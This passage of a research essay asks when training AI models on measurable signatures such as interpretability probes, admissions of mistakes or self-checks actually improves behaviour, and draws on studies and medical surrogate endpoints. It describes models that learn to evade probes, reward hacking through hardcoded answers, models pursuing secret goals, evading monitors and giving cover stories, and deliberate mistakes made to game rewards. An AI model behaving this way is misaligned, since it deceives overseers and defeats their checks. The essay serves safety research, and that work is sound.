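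The evidence is limited but mildly reassuring. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, refitting the probes during training made little difference to how often the models ended up honest. That doesn't show whether the models became harder to probe, which is Nanda's concern. In the same study, new probes did well after ordinary reinforcement learning. One fitted to examples from the programming task detected the cheating perfectly, even though the general deception probes had failed. But the researchers could label those examples with certainty, because a program can check whether a solution contains hardcoded answers. To fit a new probe for subtle dishonesty, a developer needs labelled examples of it from the finished model, and those are hard to get if the model has learned to hide it.

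How the probe is used in training may also matter. A developer can adjust the weights directly through the probe, using exact information about how to change the activations to lower the score. Or the developer can use the probe only to compute a reward, as in the two experiments in the previous section. Nanda finds the reward less worrying because it provides less information about how to beat the probe. Another participant in the discussion expected the opposite, arguing that direct adjustment defeats one particular probe, while reinforcement learning produces habits that get past many.

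In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for giving harmful answers that a probe failed to detect. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so most of it came from changes in what the models wrote. Such changes could also mislead other probes, including those on a frozen copy of the model, though a reader might notice them.

### Turning activations into text

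A probe answers one question that somebody thought to ask. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language and can bring up things that nobody was looking for, which makes them attractive as held-out checks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool from Anthropic. It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. A verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description of it. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

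‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction ĥ. The idea is that a description containing enough information to rebuild the activation should also tell a reader what the activation represents.

Good reconstruction is a signature used as a training target. The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so a private code would score just as well. The researchers guard against this by first training both parts on ordinary summaries of text and then applying a KL penalty. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, reconstruction rose from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions also became more informative, for example about a user's likely occupation, so training on the signature worked here.

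The check was imperfect because the tool makes things up. For example, it may claim that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. The general theme of its descriptions is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for themes and repetition.

The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model seemed to suspect, without saying so, that it was being tested. Nobody can check such a finding against the model's actual beliefs. But the tool's descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real conversations, and less often when the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. Both results are what we would expect if the tool works.

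*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) proposes a tool whose output is easier to verify. It takes a direction in a model's activations and writes example texts that should produce activations in that direction. Anyone can check this by running the original model on the texts. On a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, Feng's tool reproduced unfamiliar activations better than a natural language autoencoder did. The check confirms only that the texts activate the direction, so a person still has to work out what the texts have in common. Anthropic also uses a simpler method, the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents at each layer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report early results in which an improved version is better at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

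These tools matter more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore made it a priority to monitor activations for problems that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey writes that the change makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitoring. Lindsey adds that the team has helped investigate recent misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems. Nanda's doubt that interpretability was useful enough to protect is now harder to maintain, although a tool that makes things up gives some support to his doubt about interpretability's reliability.

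It is also unclear how independent these tools are of probes. Both read the same activations, so training that changes the activations to escape a probe might make the tools inaccurate too. Nanda lists this as an open question. Until it is answered, a developer who trains on a probe shouldn't assume that a text description of the same activations is an independent check.

Developers can act on such a tool's output without training on it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. Correcting such data removes a cause of the behaviour. Penalising the model whenever a description mentions Russian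 might also have stopped the behaviour, but it would have rewarded any change in the activations that kept the word out of the description.

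## How to test whether a signature is a lever

Suppose a developer tests a signature by measuring it in 50 existing models, none of them trained on it, and finds that it has a correlation of 0.9 with good behavior. The correlation may not hold for a 51st model that is trained on the signature, because that model gets its high score in a different way. For example, if larger models both score higher and behave better, size alone could explain the correlation, and training a small model to score higher won't make it behave like a large one.

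*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) draws the same distinction for companies that use automated tests to decide whether to release a change to an AI product. A company may know that its test agrees with human judges on individual answers and ranks different models correctly, but still not know whether a change that raises the test score will help users. To find out, it needs a record of how each past change affected both the score and users.

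### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. The best-known example of a surrogate endpoint failing comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors had no verified evidence that this reduced the risk of sudden death.

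The CAST researchers first tried the drugs on each patient. If a drug suppressed the extra beats, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. They stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when too many patients died. Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The mechanism remains uncertain. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) mentions the suggestion that the drugs slow electrical conduction in the heart, which makes it easier for a signal to circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm.

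A later analysis of CAST and its successor found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of dying from an arrhythmia than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The risk was still 34% lower after adjustment for age, medical history and other factors. So a good response to the drugs was a sign of a healthier heart, yet two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate among patients who responded well.

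Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had just proposed a strict standard for surrogates. A test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it affects the outcome. In simplified form, this requires

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

A surrogate must help predict the outcome, and patients with the same surrogate result must do equally well whether they take the drug or a placebo. This rule did not hold for encainide and flecainide. If it had, fewer extra heartbeats would have meant fewer deaths.

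Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a signature that works as a target for supervised fine-tuning might fail under reinforcement learning.

A surrogate can satisfy these criteria without causing the outcome, which is a known weakness. Suppose an infection causes both fever and death, and nobody without the infection has a fever. An antibiotic that clears the infection removes the fever and prevents the deaths. Fever then meets Prentice's criteria, because patients with the same temperature have the same risk whichever treatment they got. But a drug that only lowers temperature would remove the fever without saving anybody. Randomly assigning the treatment doesn't prevent the mistake of thinking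 that fever causes the deaths, because it doesn't randomize which patients have a fever after treatment.

The worst case is the surrogate paradox, which Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues discuss in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023). A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen because the treatment does harm by another route, or because an unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. It can also happen if the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in others. For example, training might increase a model's self-checking on easy questions, where it does no good, and reduce it on hard ones. Average self-checking could then rise while accuracy fell. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe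 and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reports that statisticians have since found conditions, some of them testable, that rule out the paradox on average.

Another approach is to compare the effect on the surrogate with the effect on the outcome across many trials. Schultzberg applies this to changes in AI products. In one invented example, a support assistant's test score explains 60% of the variation in how much changes help users. By Schultzberg's formulas, a change that raises the measured score by one percentage point still has about a 33% chance of not helping. The score would have to rise by about 3.8 points to reduce that chance to 5%. For 183 real changes from an archive of experiments by the website Upworthy, the relationship was so weak that none could be approved under Schultzberg's rule without a live test.

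### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which people change what they do to get a better result from a decision rule. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more, but this raises their skill only if contributing makes people better programmers, and not if skilled programmers simply contribute more.

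Miller and colleagues measure the effect of a rule as

improvement = average skill after people respond to the rule − average skill before.

They say a rule encourages improvement if this number is positive and gaming if it is zero or negative. They prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also work out what causes what.

The proof uses the rule designer to answer a causal question. If skill and contributions are directly linked but nobody knows which causes the other, we can ask the designer for a rule that raises skill when every change except a change in contributions is too hard for applicants to make. The designer will find such a rule if contributions cause skill, and will have to report that none exists if skill causes contributions. Repeating the question for every link gives the direction of every arrow in a causal diagram, which observational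 data alone generally can't do. The proof assumes that wherever one variable causes another, some change to the cause would raise the effect.

Good incentives may still be possible, because we can answer causal questions with experiments. A developer can experiment on a model much more easily than a company can on its applicants.

Miller and colleagues also show that a rule can encourage improvement through a signature that has no effect on the behaviour. Suppose that study raises skill, skill raises a test score, and the rule looks only at the score. People can study, or they can raise the score directly. In their example, the cost of changing study by a and the score by b is

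½ × (C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²),

and average skill changes by −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is −0.5, raising both together is cheaper than raising them separately, and skill goes up by 0.5. If C₁₂ is zero, people raise only the score. If it is +0.5, they let their skill fall by 0.5.

Some changes to a model are easier than others for training to find and reinforce. To tell whether a signature is a lever, a developer therefore needs to know both what causes the behaviour and which ways of raising the score are easiest for training to find.

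### Testing a signature on a model

The easiest test doesn't require a model. The developer writes down the reward, works out which output would earn the most, and looks for lazy outputs that would earn nearly as much. This kind of arithmetic showed that some calibration rewards favour giving up. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward that added points for good habits to points for correct answers. By step 1,302 of training, the reward was still rising, and only a test on held-out questions revealed that accuracy was falling.

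Suppose such a reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.2 for each of four good habits. A wrong answer that displays all four scores 0.8, almost as much as a right answer that displays none. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding the habits only when the answer is correct, because adjusting the points would replace one loophole with another. This works only if the developer can check the answers. Developers also can't use this arithmetic to find loopholes nobody has thought of, or to predict whether a model will learn to exploit a known one during training.

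A developer can also change the signature directly and see whether the behaviour changes. They could, for example, delete the self-checks from a model's reasoning and compare its answers with and without them, or steer the activations along a probe's direction, as in the Countdown experiment. If the answers get worse without the self-checks, that is evidence that checking helps. If they don't, training on self-checks could still work, just as rewarding test scores can make people study. Editing text or activations differs from training, so Prentice's warning about comparing different treatments applies here too.

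Only a training run shows which changes training makes most easily. A useful small experiment measures the behaviour on questions kept out of training and includes a control run with the same amount of similar training but no pressure on the signature. It should also use several starting models, because the result from one may not hold for others. Measurement noise can make a good signature look weak. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the score and on users have a squared correlation of 0.6, but measurement error reduces it to 0.24 in the company's records.

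Training can also make the measure of behaviour less accurate. Suppose a judge model accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Before training, 70% of the answers are good, so the judge accepts 66% of all answers. Training reduces the share of good answers to 65% but makes the bad ones more persuasive, so the judge now accepts 30% of those. It accepts 69% of all answers, and the model seems to have improved. Schultzberg shows that a judge with constant accuracy changes only the apparent size of an effect, but a change in the judge's accuracy can reverse the effect's apparent direction. The developer should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on the trained model.

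Even a signature that improves behaviour at first may stop doing so under more pressure, so the developer should keep pushing until the score and the behaviour part. Best-of-n sampling is a convenient way to start, because its KL divergence from the original policy is exactly known:

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of their curve for true quality, d(α − βd), using results for n up to 1,000, and it still fitted the results for n up to 60,000.

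A developer could use the same curve to predict from early results that quality will peak, but could estimate only roughly where. Suppose true quality rises by 0.511 points when the model keeps the best of 4 answers and by 0.717 when it keeps the best of 16. The curve then peaks at about n = 150. If the second measurement were 0.70 instead, the predicted peak would be at about n = 80, and if it were 0.73, at about n = 280.

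Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning produced similar true quality at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Sampling is therefore a useful preview of training, but it doesn't replace a training run. The Countdown probe worked well for choosing among 16 answers and still failed as a reward.

### An example: admitting mistakes

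Suppose the signature is how often a model admits a mistake when asked about it. A developer first has to decide whether this signature stands for honesty under questioning or for good conduct before anyone asks.

If a model earns a point for each mistake it admits, its best policy is to make a mistake every time and admit it. Rewarding accurate reports, including reports that a right answer was right, is better, but deliberate mistakes can still earn more than honest attempts. Suppose a model's honest attempts are right 70% of the time, and it judges them correctly 80% of the time. An honest attempt then earns 0.8 points on average, while a deliberate mistake that the model always admits earns 1. Adding a bonus of more than about 0.29 points for each right answer removes the incentive to make mistakes on purpose.

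In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes by fine-tuning it on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Half the answers were deliberately wrong. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned model long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline or sharing the user's location with an outsider. They told the model to keep the goal confidential and questioned it when it finished.

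They also intervened directly on the signature by putting an admission into the conversation, without any training. When they inserted an earlier reply in which GPT-4.1 seemed to have admitted to a secret goal, the model still revealed none of the details. Forcing the start of the reply worked better on Claude Sonnet 4, which was already more forthcoming and now revealed everything. But when the prompt also supplied an innocent cover story, the share of true details fell by 40–48% in three of the four tasks. The wording of an admission is therefore not enough to make a model honest.

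Training had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The score rose from 0 to 0.98, and the model falsely admitted to a secret goal at most 1% of the time. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Training on admissions was a lever for honesty under questioning but not for conduct, because the model still pursued the secret goals as successfully as before and evaded a monitor just as often.

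The model may also have confessed because training made it less obedient to system prompts in general, and its system prompt had told it to keep its goal secret. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but probably wasn't the main cause.

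Another of their experiments supports their claim. They collected hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, and built two training sets, one in which the model's reports on its answers matched the truth and one in which they matched what the model believed. Both sets contained admissions, but training on the first produced hardly any of the wider honesty, while training on the second produced much of it. The wider honesty depended on whether the admissions were sincere, which a count of admissions doesn't measure. A more direct control would make a model equally disobedient without training it to admit anything, then count its confessions.

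Li and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training, so their results don't show what more training would do. The table lists the results that would count for and against using admissions as a training target for honesty.

| Test | Counts in favour | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the best-scoring output | A right answer with an accurate report | A deliberate mistake, or an admission after every answer |
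| Insert an admission | The model's later statements become more truthful | The model denies it or offers a cover story |
| Train on admissions | The model reveals kinds of fault that training didn't cover, more often than a control does | It admits only the kinds of mistake it trained on, or the control confesses as often |
| Train harder | Admissions level off at the true number of mistakes | Admissions rise past the true number of mistakes |

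A developer who wants the honesty without the side effects can train a separate copy. Li and colleagues had the trained model answer questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. It was slightly worse at detecting secret goals, considerably worse at revealing the details, and no longer resisted cover stories, but it still did far better than the original.

### Will small experiments predict larger models?

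A signature that passes these tests on a small model could still fail on a larger one, which may find ways to raise the score that the small model can't. A small model may also cheat because the task is too hard for it to do honestly, so a signature that fails there could pass on a larger model that finds honest work easier.

The evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. The larger of Gao and colleagues' two policies gained less from training, but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same. That is reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In other experiments, larger models did worse on reward hacking after consistency training, but told fewer undetected lies after training with an accurate lie detector.

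A failed test may be as hard to generalise as a successful one. In medicine, for example, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST result too widely, to patients with heart conditions the trial never covered.

Schultzberg's method assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. A much larger model could easily violate it. Developers can reduce this risk by running the small experiment at several model sizes. If the benefit shrinks steadily as models grow, a good result from the smallest model doesn't justify going ahead. Developers also need to repeat the held-out measurements on the final model.

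Testing has to continue after that, because a company that stops checking the changes its score approves won't notice if the score stops working. Schultzberg recommends sending a random fraction of approved changes to a live test. Similarly, a developer could have experts examine a random sample of cases where a model reports no mistake. If they examine 300 and find no hidden mistakes, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce at least one mistake in 300 cases about 95% of the time. This works only if the experts can recognise the mistakes.
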